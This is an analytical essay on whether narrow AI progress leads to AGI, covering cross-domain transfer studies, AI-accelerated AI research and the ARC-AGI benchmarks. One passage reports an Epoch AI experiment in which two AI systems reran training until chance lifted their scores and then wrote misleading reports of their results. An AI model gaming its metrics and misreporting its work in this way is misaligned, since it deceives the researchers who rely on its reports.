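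He argues that models now leave routine work to tools and keep their own capacity for harder problems. His evidence is a rotation in the factor, whose weights shifted by 6.4 degrees when he added DeepSeek V3, much more than when he added any earlier model. Removing DeepSeek V3 from the full set shifts the weights by 5.6 degrees, so the finding depends heavily on that one model.

Krakauer makes a stronger point when he criticizes tests that forbid tools, which he compares to measuring the intelligence of a literate person who isn't allowed to write anything down. But his conclusion that AI is not developing toward AGI doesn't follow from the fall in the general factor. The factor measures how models differ from one another, not how much they can do. If every model could do everything a person can, they might all get full marks, leaving no variation for a general factor to explain.

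### Training on one task and testing on others

Researchers can find out whether one ability helps another by training separate copies of one model on different subjects, then testing every copy on all the subjects. The copies have the same size, date and pretraining, so these can't explain any differences between them. Most such experiments since 2025 use the reinforcement-learning method behind DeepSeek's R1-Zero.

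In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-4B, an open model with about 4 billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba. They trained each copy on 5,000 problems in mathematics, science, logic or puzzles. The logic problems were about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. The table gives each copy's gain, in percentage points, between the first and last steps of training.

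| Trained on | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on almost any subject improved performance in mathematics, and logic problems helped nearly as much as mathematics problems did. Training on other subjects hardly improved performance in logic. The copy of the model trained on logic scored 98 percent in it, while the other copies scored 33 percent or below. Performance on puzzles depended even more clearly on training with puzzles.

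*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern with larger models. The study trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion weights on six subjects, using 3,000 problems from each. The models got better at mathematics, coding and science after training on other subjects. They improved much less at logic, predicting a program's output and reading tables unless they practiced them. Training on other subjects also helped less on hard tests than on easy ones, even in mathematics and coding.

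Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *REASONING GYM*, reported some of the largest gains in one subject from training on another. They trained a 3-billion-weight model on algorithmic tasks, which involve carrying out a procedure step by step. Its score on algebra problems it had not practiced rose from 24 to 53 percent, and its geometry score from 1 to 23 percent. Training on games raised the algebra score by 22 points. But copies trained on algebra or games did slightly worse on Chollet's ARC puzzles than before the training.

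Training a model in mathematics often improves its coding, and the reverse, though not always. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open models with the versions their developers had started from. Models trained only on mathematics gained 2.2 points in mathematics and 4.8 in coding. Those trained only on code gained 9.5 points in coding and 15.4 in mathematics.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, got a different result with a 7-billion-weight model. Training on a standard set of mathematics problems lowered its average coding score from 67 to 61 percent. Training on a game of combining given numbers to reach a target lowered it to 30 percent. Even so, the model may not have forgotten how to program. Training the same model on code lowered its scores in other subjects, partly because the model picked up a rigid style of answering and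 the scoring software could no longer find its answers. A version that had already learned to follow instructions mostly improved in other subjects after the same training.

In the comparison by Hu and colleagues, models trained on mathematics, code or both improved by 11.1 points in mathematics and 5.8 in coding, but lost 0.3 points on knowledge-heavy tests, which covered medicine, law, finance and checking facts against tables. This is not surprising, because nobody can work out a drug's side effects or the wording of a statute by reasoning more carefully. In a controlled experiment, they then trained copies of a 1.5-billion-weight model on different subjects, using 40,000 problems for each. The copies trained on mathematics or code got worse at the knowledge-heavy tests. Training on knowledge-heavy questions improved a copy's mathematics but not its results on the knowledge-heavy tests.

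Across all 18 open models, Hu and colleagues report an average gain of 2.9 points in the subjects a model had trained on and an average loss of 3.2 points in the others. Outside their training subjects, twelve models got worse and six got better, with changes ranging from a loss of 28 points to a gain of 24. Eight got worse even in the subjects they had trained on. The models also came from different developers, so the controlled experiments are better evidence about what training on one subject does.

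The order of training matters too. Yang and colleagues found that a model trained on science scored 38 percent on a science test, but only 25 percent after further training on mathematics. A model trained on mathematics first and science second scored 41 percent. Training on several subjects together often avoids this loss. A copy trained on mathematics, science and logic together scored 95 percent on logic, while one trained on logic alone scored 88 percent. Cheng and colleagues also found that mixed training was usually about as good as training only on the tested subject, and sometimes better. A developer can therefore produce a broad model by adding more subjects, even if none of them helps the others much.

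### New skills or old ones brought out?

When practice on logic problems improves a model's mathematics almost as much as practice on mathematics does, the model probably didn't learn much new mathematics from either. It may have learned to work step by step, check its answer and present it in the expected form. Reinforcement learning would then have *elicited*, or brought out, an ability the model had already acquired from the enormous amount of mathematics in its pretraining text.

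Cheng and colleagues mention several results that support this explanation. In some experiments, models improved at mathematics after training on a single example, or even with random or wrong rewards. The effect was strong in Qwen models and much weaker in others. The results of Stojanovski and colleagues also depended on the model. The same kind of mathematics training raised a Qwen model's score on a well-known benchmark from 48.5 to 58.2 percent, but a similarly sized Llama model's score only from 45.1 to 46.2 percent.

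Researchers can look for elicitation by giving the original model many attempts. If it has a probability p of solving a problem on one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem in only 2 percent of attempts has a 73 percent chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. If training raises its success rate per attempt to 60 percent, its benchmark score will jump, although the model could already find the solution and has mainly become more reliable.

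Cheng and colleagues made this comparison on a hard mathematics contest. Their trained 7-billion-weight model did better than the original when each had a few attempts, but the original caught up at 64 attempts. The larger trained model stayed ahead of its original throughout. On logic-grid puzzles, in which the solver works out facts such as who lives in which house, both trained models solved problems that the originals did not solve even with many attempts, which suggests that they had acquired a new skill. Performance on this kind of task also improved little without training on it specifically. On this evidence, transfer was easiest where the model already had the ability, and new skills were usually limited to tasks similar to those used in training.

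*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that training on ordinary chat requests improved mathematics and coding nearly as much as training on mathematics with checked answers. The chat training used a reward model, a second network that scores replies according to human preferences. Improvement in open-ended conversation, by contrast, required the reward model and was greater when the training requests were more open-ended. A model that can improve at mathematics by practicing conversation probably had the mathematical ability already, so the gains from chat training may not show a common reasoning ability, although they can be cited as evidence for one.

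All these models are small by current standards. The largest has 32 billion weights, less than a fifth as many as GPT-3 had in 2020. Each practiced briefly on a narrow set of problems, whereas companies train their best models on many subjects at once with far more computation. Cheng and colleagues saw more signs of new skills in their larger model. Hu and colleagues found that larger models mostly gained more in the subjects they had practiced. We can't tell from either result how much transfer there is in the leading models of 2026, because their developers don't publish experiments of this kind.

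### The uneven profile

Comparing models only with one another can't reveal a weakness they all share. If every model scores zero on a test, the scores have no variance, so the test drops out of the calculation and the general factor stays as large as before. Researchers have to compare models with people to find such gaps.

Hendrycks and colleagues did this with their ten abilities, each worth up to ten points. GPT-4 scored 27 in total and GPT-5 scored 57, divided as follows.

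| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |

Seven abilities improved and three stayed the same. Mathematics, reasoning and hearing accounted for 19 of the 30 points gained. The improvement was therefore broad but uneven.

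AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* describes GPT-5 as "roughly halfway to AGI" by this measure, but halfway in points is not necessarily halfway in time or effort. The two models appeared 29 months apart, so at the same rate GPT-5's successors would gain the missing 43 points by early 2029. But 23 of those points belong to the three abilities that did not improve between the two models, so the projection holds only if those abilities begin to improve.

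An average also lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that a severe deficit in one faculty usually impairs a person's functioning as a whole. Instead of the ordinary average, it combines a range of averages, some of which penalize weak scores heavily. For example, a system that scores 0.5 on each of two abilities and one that scores 0.9 and 0.1 both have an ordinary average of 0.5. The geometric mean, which is the square root of the product, is 0.5 for the first system but 0.3 for the second. Under the paper's combined measure, GPT-5's score falls to about 24 percent.

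The rescoring used the same test results, so it adds no evidence about what GPT-5 can do. It shows how much a claim about distance from AGI depends on whether one ability can compensate for another.

Haznitrama and colleagues compared models and people in finer detail. In one test, the player searches boxes for hidden tokens and has to avoid boxes that can no longer contain one. People struggled mainly to remember which boxes they had opened, and when the researchers showed them the full history of their moves, their average score rose from 0.90 to 0.98 out of 1. The models always had the full history, yet several scored close to zero on the harder version with pictures. When the researchers also described the boxes in words, one of GPT-5's scores rose from 0.63 to 0.99. The descriptions added no information about the game, so GPT-5 had struggled to use what it saw.

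They also ranked the versions of their tests by difficulty. For GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the ranking was about as similar to a person's as one person's was to another's. The other eight models' rankings showed no such similarity, and some of these models did relatively better where people did worse. GPT-5 came out more than a year before GPT-6 Astra, so its weaknesses may be out of date. But the result is a reason not to assume that a machine that matches people on a hard task can also do whatever people find easier.

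### What each view can take from this

Supporters of the continuity view can point out that training a model only on logic may also improve it at mathematics and science. If the training merely elicited those abilities, supporters can reply that the model must have acquired them during pretraining, while learning to predict the next word. A single training task would then have produced many abilities, as Agüera y Arcas argues. But the pretraining text contains mathematics, science and code, so the model may have learned each from its own examples. We therefore can't determine from elicitation whether pretraining produced a general ability or a large collection of separate ones.

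The general factor supports continuity less than its size suggests. It is good reason to expect that a new model with an excellent science score will also do well on most of the other tests in Zhu's collection. But it doesn't show that the work that raised the science score also raised the other scores, and it provides no evidence about abilities the collection doesn't test.

Defenders of the independence view can point out that three abilities, including storing long-term memories, did not improve between GPT-4 and GPT-5 despite rapid progress in mathematics and reasoning. The experiments with logic and puzzles also fit the claim that developers make models broader by covering one kind of task after another. But they don't support the stronger claim that narrow abilities are isolated, since training on algorithmic tasks more than doubled a model's score in algebra.

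These experiments all measured changes during training, and none tested whether a model could keep learning from experience after its weights were fixed, so they also don't show that lasting memory is a separate problem. A score of zero on a memory test shows that current models lack the ability, but not how much their existing abilities would help in building it.

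## Can narrow AI hasten or delay AGI without being a step toward it?

A language model that can't store new memories may still help someone build a system that can, by writing the code for an experiment or earning the money to run it. Gamers who bought graphics cards in the 2000s similarly helped AI by funding the development of the chips later used to train AlexNet. Narrow AI can also delay AGI, for instance if companies that sell it hire people who would otherwise be researching what AI still lacks.

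Suppose the independence view is right about ideas, and AGI requires one discovery that uses no ideas from narrow AI. Suppose also that finding it will take 300 researcher-years, starting in 2026. If ten researchers can divide the work evenly, they will finish in 30 years, in 2056. Narrow AI could still change that date in several ways.

| Effect of narrow AI | Researchers | Speed of each | AGI arrives |
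|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1 | 2056 |
| Profits pay for ten more people, and better tools speed up everyone | 20 | 1.5 | 2036 |
| Well-paid jobs draw half the researchers away | 5 | 1 | 2086 |
| Jobs draw half away, but tools speed up the rest | 5 | 3 | 2046 |

In every row, the finished AGI contains no ideas from narrow AI. But a forecaster who ignored narrow AI and predicted 2056 would be 20 years too late in the second row and 30 years too early in the third. A real search doesn't take a fixed amount of work, because someone may get lucky, but more people and better tools still shorten the average wait.

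### Money and chips

Customers pay for narrow AI because it is useful now, and companies spend much of the money on computing power. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports that the leading AI companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a rate of eightfold a year in 2026.

A data center that trains language models could also train LeCun's JEPA or Sutton's continually learning agents, if its owner allowed it. On the independence view, the spending hastens AGI only if some of it reaches people looking for the missing idea. Some probably does. LeCun, Sutton and Tworek have all started or joined new companies to pursue other methods, and the success of language models probably made investors more interested in these companies.

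Narrow AI also helps design AI hardware. Google has used AlphaChip, a program that only arranges components on a chip, to design several generations of the processors it trains its models on. Other researchers dispute how much better AlphaChip is than older layout software. Any advantage it has could make AGI research cheaper without contributing to a theory of intelligence.

### How much AI research does AI do?

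The largest effect may come from language models that do part of AI research. Defenders of the independence view who regard these models as narrow have to count that work as help from narrow AI.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its products and research software, up from the low single digits in early 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much as they would have without AI.

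Claude did best when someone else had set the goal. In one test, it had to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview had made it 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. But Anthropic says Claude is still far behind people at choosing which goals to pursue.

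OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar division of labor. By mid-August, the company's research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of AI agent work for every day of human work. People still set the priorities and judged the results, and high-level planning accounted for very little of what the agents wrote. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

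These are measures of activity, and the companies that publish them also sell the tools. The best outside estimate of how much faster the research goes is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their previous pace on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance.

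The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when one includes other companies' models. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't check the reasoning behind the 80 percent. Still, the result surprised some well-informed people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

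Agents seem much less capable in everyday research than on benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates of the task length, in human working time, at which agents succeed four times out of five. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives about 27 hours for the best models in September, which is 133 times the roughly 12 minutes estimated from OpenAI's records of its own research. Part of the gap may come from tasks that nobody could have completed, an objection Naam discusses. But benchmark tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, which much real research lacks.

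### Can AI find the missing idea?

If AI systems could do all of AI research, they could design their own successors, which might then design better ones, a process called *recursive self-improvement*. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that a naive extrapolation from METR's findings implies AI far beyond human ability within a year. Narrow systems could lead to AGI by this route without resembling it, as long as they were good enough at research to find out how to build it.

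Defenders of the independence view can reply that research requires general intelligence, at least when it depends on a new idea. Anthropic answers that AI rarely advances through "eureka" moments. It says that ideas as important as the transformer come years apart, and that between them researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. This is a good answer if AGI needs only more work of that kind. But on the independence view, AGI needs another discovery at least as important as the transformer, and Anthropic doesn't explain why faster routine work would produce one.

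The research organization Epoch AI has tested whether AI can make a more modest discovery. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training technique. Epoch AI compared their attempts with a technique that people had recently published and neither system had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. After an adjustment for slower training, the better attempt achieved 15 percent of the human technique's improvement. Both systems also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance gave them better scores, then wrote misleading reports about their results.

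Newer models still didn't match the published technique, even though they had probably seen it during training, so a shortage of ideas was not the only problem. This evidence covers only one technique, and Owen and Bye say recent models do far better than models would have a year earlier.

In an experiment at Anthropic, by contrast, agents had to find a way for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. They recovered 97 percent of the performance that weak supervision normally loses, while two human researchers recovered 23 percent in a week. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models. An agent can try many approaches when it has a reliable score to improve, but nobody has such a score for undiscovered ideas about general intelligence.

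The tools could still help someone looking for that idea. A researcher with an unusual theory may once have needed two programmers and six months to test it. If an agent can do the programming in a week, the researcher can test more theories, even if the agent could never have thought of any of them.

### Why more code need not mean as much more discovery

Writing code is only one part of AI research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) also lists coming up with ideas, deciding which to pursue, and analyzing experiments. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR who was giving a personal view, used two standard economic formulas to estimate what eight times as much code is worth. The first is

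U = M^β

where M is the increase in code, β is the share of time that researchers used to spend on coding, and U is the increase in what a researcher gets done. If β is one half, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. The second formula allows for computing power, which researchers also need for their experiments:

R = U^0.55 × C^0.45

Here C is the factor by which computing power grows and R is the factor by which research speeds up. If computing power stays the same (C = 1), eight times as much code makes research only about 1.8 times as fast.

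Even that may be too high, because the new code may do less per line. In an early-2025 trial, programmers who were allowed to use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code to finish a task. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as wordy as before, which Kwa calls a "sketchy" central estimate, the real increase is about 4.4-fold. The formulas then give 2.1 for the researcher and 1.5 for research as a whole. People also use AI to write code they would not have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include writing a program to diagram a project's tasks and redoing a project's entire statistical analysis for a single check.

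On the other hand, Kwa assumes that AI speeds up only coding. If AI also made the rest of a researcher's work 1.3 times as fast, the first formula would give 3.2 instead of 2.8.

OpenAI's figures show how a large gain in coding can lead to a smaller gain in experiments. In *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous forum user reads charts that OpenAI published in November as showing an eightfold rise in code per contributor but little recent growth in experiments per researcher. Experiments compete for the same chips, and agents can't increase the supply by writing more code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that it takes a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm has improved a model.

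Cotra works in the opposite direction, starting from METR's estimate that the pace of progress has doubled. Some progress comes from larger training runs, so the rate at which researchers find better methods must have more than doubled, perhaps rising two to three times. Finding those methods takes both labor and computing power. If the two matter equally, labor must have sped up by the square of that number, or four to nine times. Because researchers find the easiest ideas first, Cotra's rough final estimate is a tenfold speedup. Anthropic's staff informally estimate a speedup of about twelve times, but such impressions can be badly wrong. In an early-2025 METR study, programmers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower.

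In *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, Linch (2026) compares this with the Manhattan Project. If the physicists at Los Alamos had thought twice as fast, they would not have had an atomic bomb in half the time, because they also had to wait for enormous factories in Tennessee and Washington State to produce the uranium and plutonium.

### The case that language models delay AGI

In June 2024 Chollet told Patel that OpenAI had "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". Afifi-Sabet (2026) quoted the remark two years later in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*. Chollet's reasons were that OpenAI had caused the leading companies to stop publishing their best research, and that excitement about language models had drawn attention and money away from everything else.

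There is good evidence that companies publish less. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it did not disclose the model's size, design or training data. Anthropic said it cut parts of METR's report because the information "could accelerate other AI developers". If that is true, withholding it slows those developers down. LeCun told Manyika that the transformer paper had about 700 citations before it was presented at a conference, because it was already online. He thinks that researchers who work in secret also fool themselves more easily, since nobody outside checks their results. But secrecy is far from complete. DeepSeek published its recipe for training a reasoning model within months of OpenAI's o1.

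LeCun also worries that one method dominates research. In May 2024 he advised students who wanted to build the next generation of AI not to work on language models, saying that large companies were already doing that work and students could add little to it. This advice could be sensible even if his technical objections to these models are wrong, because a thousand more people would probably discover less by working on the most popular method than by trying neglected ones.

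Peter Voss, who helped popularize the term AGI, blames commercial pressure for favoring narrow AI. In *No, you can’t get from Narrow AI to AGI*, published in Towards Data Science, he argues that a narrow system is usually the fastest and cheapest way to solve a single problem, because its designers can use any available shortcut. A machine built only for Go will beat an equally powerful AGI at Go. Customers and investors who compare results on a particular task will therefore choose the narrow system.

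Voss and Jovanović (2023), in *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, describe a "Narrow AI Trap" that even teams trying to build AGI can fall into. Under pressure to show results, engineers use their own intelligence to raise a benchmark score instead of building a system that can work out the problem itself. Voss and Jovanović, like Goertzel and Wigmore, expect an early AGI to do badly on existing tests, so a team that kept working toward AGI would seem to be falling behind.

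Voss's argument about customers is partly out of date. Companies now earn most of their AI revenue from general-purpose language models, because they can sell the same model to programmers, lawyers and students. Commercial pressure in 2026 therefore favors breadth, but it may still not favor the ability to keep learning, which Voss considers essential, because a model that changes with every conversation is harder to test and control.

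### The missing rival

Defenders of language models reply that no rival method has yet matched the models' results. Voss and Jovanović, who prefer designs called cognitive architectures, concede that in several decades none has shown enough commercial promise to attract much funding. Voss runs a company that is developing one. Without a working rival, it is hard to show that language models are holding back another method.

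Critics can answer that the reply is circular, because rivals need money to produce the results that would attract it. Neural networks, for example, might have succeeded sooner with more support in the long period before AlexNet. Yet AlexNet itself needed only two graphics chips. A much better method today might not need billions of dollars for a first convincing demonstration either, though it would have to beat far stronger competition than AlexNet did.

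Chollet's estimate also depends on the assumption that if language models had failed, many people would be looking for other routes to AGI. But Voss and Jovanović say that only a tiny number of AI researchers were working directly on AGI before the boom. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 researchers were trying other routes, and the boom then enlarged the field to 10,000 but reduced their share to 2 percent. Language models would seem to have crowded out the alternatives, even though the number of people working on those alternatives had doubled to 200.

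A setback as large as Chollet's would not rule out a net gain either. If AGI required 20 more years of work at the old pace, tools that doubled the pace would save 10 years and offset even his higher figure. If it required only six, they would save three, and language models would have delayed AGI overall. Chollet's and METR's numbers are too imprecise to determine whether the time saved exceeds the setback. Chollet offered his in conversation without a calculation. METR measured how fast one company improved its language models, and nobody has measured how much the same tools speed up research on the alternatives. Even Voss expects some benefit. He and Jovanović write that carefully checked answers from language models could be "extremely valuable" for teaching an AGI the general knowledge it will need.

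## What evidence would tell the two views apart?

However important a discovery is to AI, it helps decide between the continuity view and the independence view only if it was more probable on one than on the other. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of an observation under one hypothesis by its probability under the other. Here the hypotheses are the two views, not early and late dates for AGI.

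### An example with invented numbers

Suppose someone considers the two views equally likely, and a program then becomes champion at a game that no machine had mastered. This is unsurprising on the continuity view, because learning methods keep improving, and on the independence view, because engineers are good at solving problems with fixed rules. If the success was 90 percent likely on both views, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the person stays at 50 percent, however impressive the program is.

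Now suppose a language model learns unfamiliar tasks as fast as people do, although nobody prepared it for them. Say that this was 60 percent likely on the continuity view. On the independence view it would take a coincidence, such as an unrelated discovery at the same company or a mistake in the test, so say 10 percent. The ratio is 6, and Bayes's rule gives the continuity view a probability of

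(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.86

These numbers are invented, but anyone who accepts them must lower the probability of the continuity view from 50 to 31 percent if no such model appears by an agreed date. That outcome has a 40 percent probability under the continuity view and a 90 percent probability under the other view.

Multiplying by six again for every similar benchmark the model passes would overstate the evidence, giving a ratio of 216 and near certainty after three passes. Models that do well on one test usually do well on others, so once the first pass had happened, a second was likely on either view. If the second pass was 95 percent likely on the continuity view and 90 percent on the independence view, it raises the estimate only from 85.7 to 86.4 percent.

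The system's origin also matters. If the fast learner came from a new principle developed without drawing on language models or game programs, its success would be evidence for the independence view, even if the system were AGI.

### What a good test needs

A test is useful if systems that can't really learn seldom pass it, which keeps the 10 percent in the example low. If the tasks had leaked into the training data, a pass might be 70 percent likely on the continuity view and 50 percent likely on the independence view. A pass would then raise an undecided person's confidence in the continuity view only from 50 to 58 percent.

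The tasks therefore have to be new to the system, and keeping the answers secret doesn't ensure that. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes how a developer can have a model generate millions of tasks similar to the published examples, solve them, check the solutions and train on the results. The hidden tasks then resemble ones the model has already trained on. The foundation, which runs a series of tests devised by Chollet, believes this happened with its first two tests, whether intentionally or not. While solving one of its puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 correctly referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although nobody had told it which number stood for which color.

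Nobody should engineer the system for the test either. After studying a few of the foundation's puzzle games, researchers at Duke University wrote software to help language models play them. The software raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game, but on another game the score was zero with or without it. The high score reflected the researchers' understanding of the game as well as the model's.

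A good test also measures the cost of learning, as Chollet proposed. The cost may include examples, attempts, time and money.

Finally, both sides should record their predictions as probabilities beforehand, so that neither can revise them after seeing the results. Hofstadter may have been right to decide after Deep Blue that chess didn't require thought, but a critic who does this after every success never has to give up the independence view. Its opponents can protect their own view in a similar way, by claiming after each success that they had expected it.

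### The three ARC-AGI tests

Chollet's ARC-AGI series comes closest to meeting these requirements. Each task in ARC-AGI-1 (2019) consists of a few pairs of colored grids. The test-taker works out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other and applies it to a new grid. People need about 30 seconds per task. ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) has the same format, but the rules interact or have to be applied in several steps, and people need about five minutes per task.

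For four years, ARC-AGI-1 was good evidence for Chollet's distinction between skill and learning. Developers made language models more than 10,000 times larger between 2020 and early 2024, but *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that the best score on ARC-AGI-1 rose only from 20 to about 34 percent. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 reached 87.5 percent using a very large amount of computation.

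In ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026), the player gets a series of simple video games without instructions on what the keys do or how to win. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors, and the player can press a few keys or select a cell. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned. To keep the games different from one another, the designers checked whether one program could solve two of them while being less than half as long as two separate programs.

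The score depends on how many moves the system makes compared with people playing for the first time. For each level it is

S = min(1.15, h / a)²

where a is the system's number of moves and h is the number made by the median person among those who finished the level. A system that needs twice as many moves as that person gets 25 percent, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 percent. Later levels count for more in the total, which can't exceed 100 percent.

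| Test | People | Early AI scores | Best AI scores by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Two testers scored 97% and 98% | 20% in 2020 | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | At least two people solved every task | 24% for the winner of the 2025 contest | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | At least two of ten people finished every game | 0.5% or less at launch | 81.2% with standard software, 100% with developers' memory features |

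The human results for the first two tests come from *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), and most of the latest AI scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*. The statement that people can solve 100 percent of ARC-AGI-3 means that at least two people finished each game, not that a typical person could finish them all.

The two figures for ARC-AGI-3 differ because of the *harness*, the software that shows the game to the model and carries out its moves. With the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. A "provider adapter" also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with the adapter. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had made the same point about an earlier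 model. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that by December the best score with the standard harness was 81.2 percent, achieved by Claude Fable 5.2.

The higher score is a fair measure of what the whole system can do, because preserving a model's reasoning, unlike the Duke software, gives it no information about the games. A person who lost their train of thought after every move would also play badly. The lower score shows how much the system depends on help with memory. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* instead treats the gap between the two scores as a reason to distrust the higher one.

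ARC-AGI-3 meets some requirements for a good test better than others. Its hidden games differ from the published ones, and the official results exclude software written for the test. But companies had more than five months to practice on games of their own before Astra's release, and they don't publish their training data. The score also counts only moves, so a model can reason for any length of time between them without penalty, and its pretraining isn't counted. Astra's run with the standard harness cost $26,098 for 55 games, or about $475 a game, while the human testers earned at most about $21.

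Predictions were the weakest part of the evidence. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that Chollet found progress twice as fast as he had predicted and moved his forecast for AGI forward. That is a good sign of honesty, but his surprise doesn't show how much more likely the result was under one view than the other, since a result can surprise both sides equally. If Deutsch or Larson had published a probability for it in March, Astra's success would have been much more informative.

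The result still favors the continuity view. Astra used fewer moves than the median tested person on 96 percent of levels by writing down the rules of each game in its own shorthand. Language models came out of narrow work on translation and word prediction, and a critic who thought they could only repeat what they had read would not have expected this result. A ratio as high as six would be generous, though, because the games are small worlds in which the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the ability impressive but says the key question is how robust it is, and he expects many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

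*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) raises a different doubt, having found that models with higher ARC-AGI scores were not consistently the ones that users preferred or that did best at practical tasks. It recommends instead measuring performance over a wide range of tasks and recording how it changes with difficulty, since two systems with the same average may fail on very different things. This is a good reason not to rely on puzzles alone, but user preference doesn't measure learning either, and a model can do well at familiar practical tasks because it was trained on them.

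### Why a low score at launch proves little

Leading models scored almost nothing on ARC-AGI-3 when it appeared, but this is weak evidence that earlier progress had been narrow, because a low score at launch is likely on both views. The designers look for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, in order to measure what they call the "residual gap" between the two. They can find such tasks as long as any gap remains.

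Models have caught up faster on each new version of ARC-AGI. It took five years for a model to pass 85 percent on ARC-AGI-1, less than 15 months on ARC-AGI-2 and less than six months on ARC-AGI-3 (with the adapter). On the continuity view, this is because models are getting better at handling whatever is new. A defender of the independence view can answer that companies are getting faster at preparing models for each new kind of puzzle.

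Researchers could separate these explanations by keeping a copy of a model from before a test was announced and comparing it with later models from the same company. They would also choose the tasks without considering what AI finds hard, for example by drawing at random from games or software released after the model's training ended. If the old copy learned nearly as well as people, preparation for the test could not be the reason. If only the later models did, and only on the announced kind of task, the critics would have a strong case. ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, is meant to test invention, so it could be an opportunity to make this comparison.

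### Could a machine from 1911 discover general relativity?

Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test. According to a Free Press Journal article from October 2026, he would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity.

Many of the ingredients of general relativity existed by then. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory allows, and mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. Einstein didn't know that geometry well and needed his friend Marcel Grossmann to point him to it in 1912. A machine would have to work out that this geometry was relevant to gravity.

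The training data can't contain the answer if developers keep out later material. This is hard because digital archives contain misdated books and old texts with modern introductions. Conversations used to teach the model to follow instructions could also introduce modern ideas. A physicist who knows the theory may also unintentionally steer the machine through the questions. Testers could reduce that risk by fixing every question in advance.

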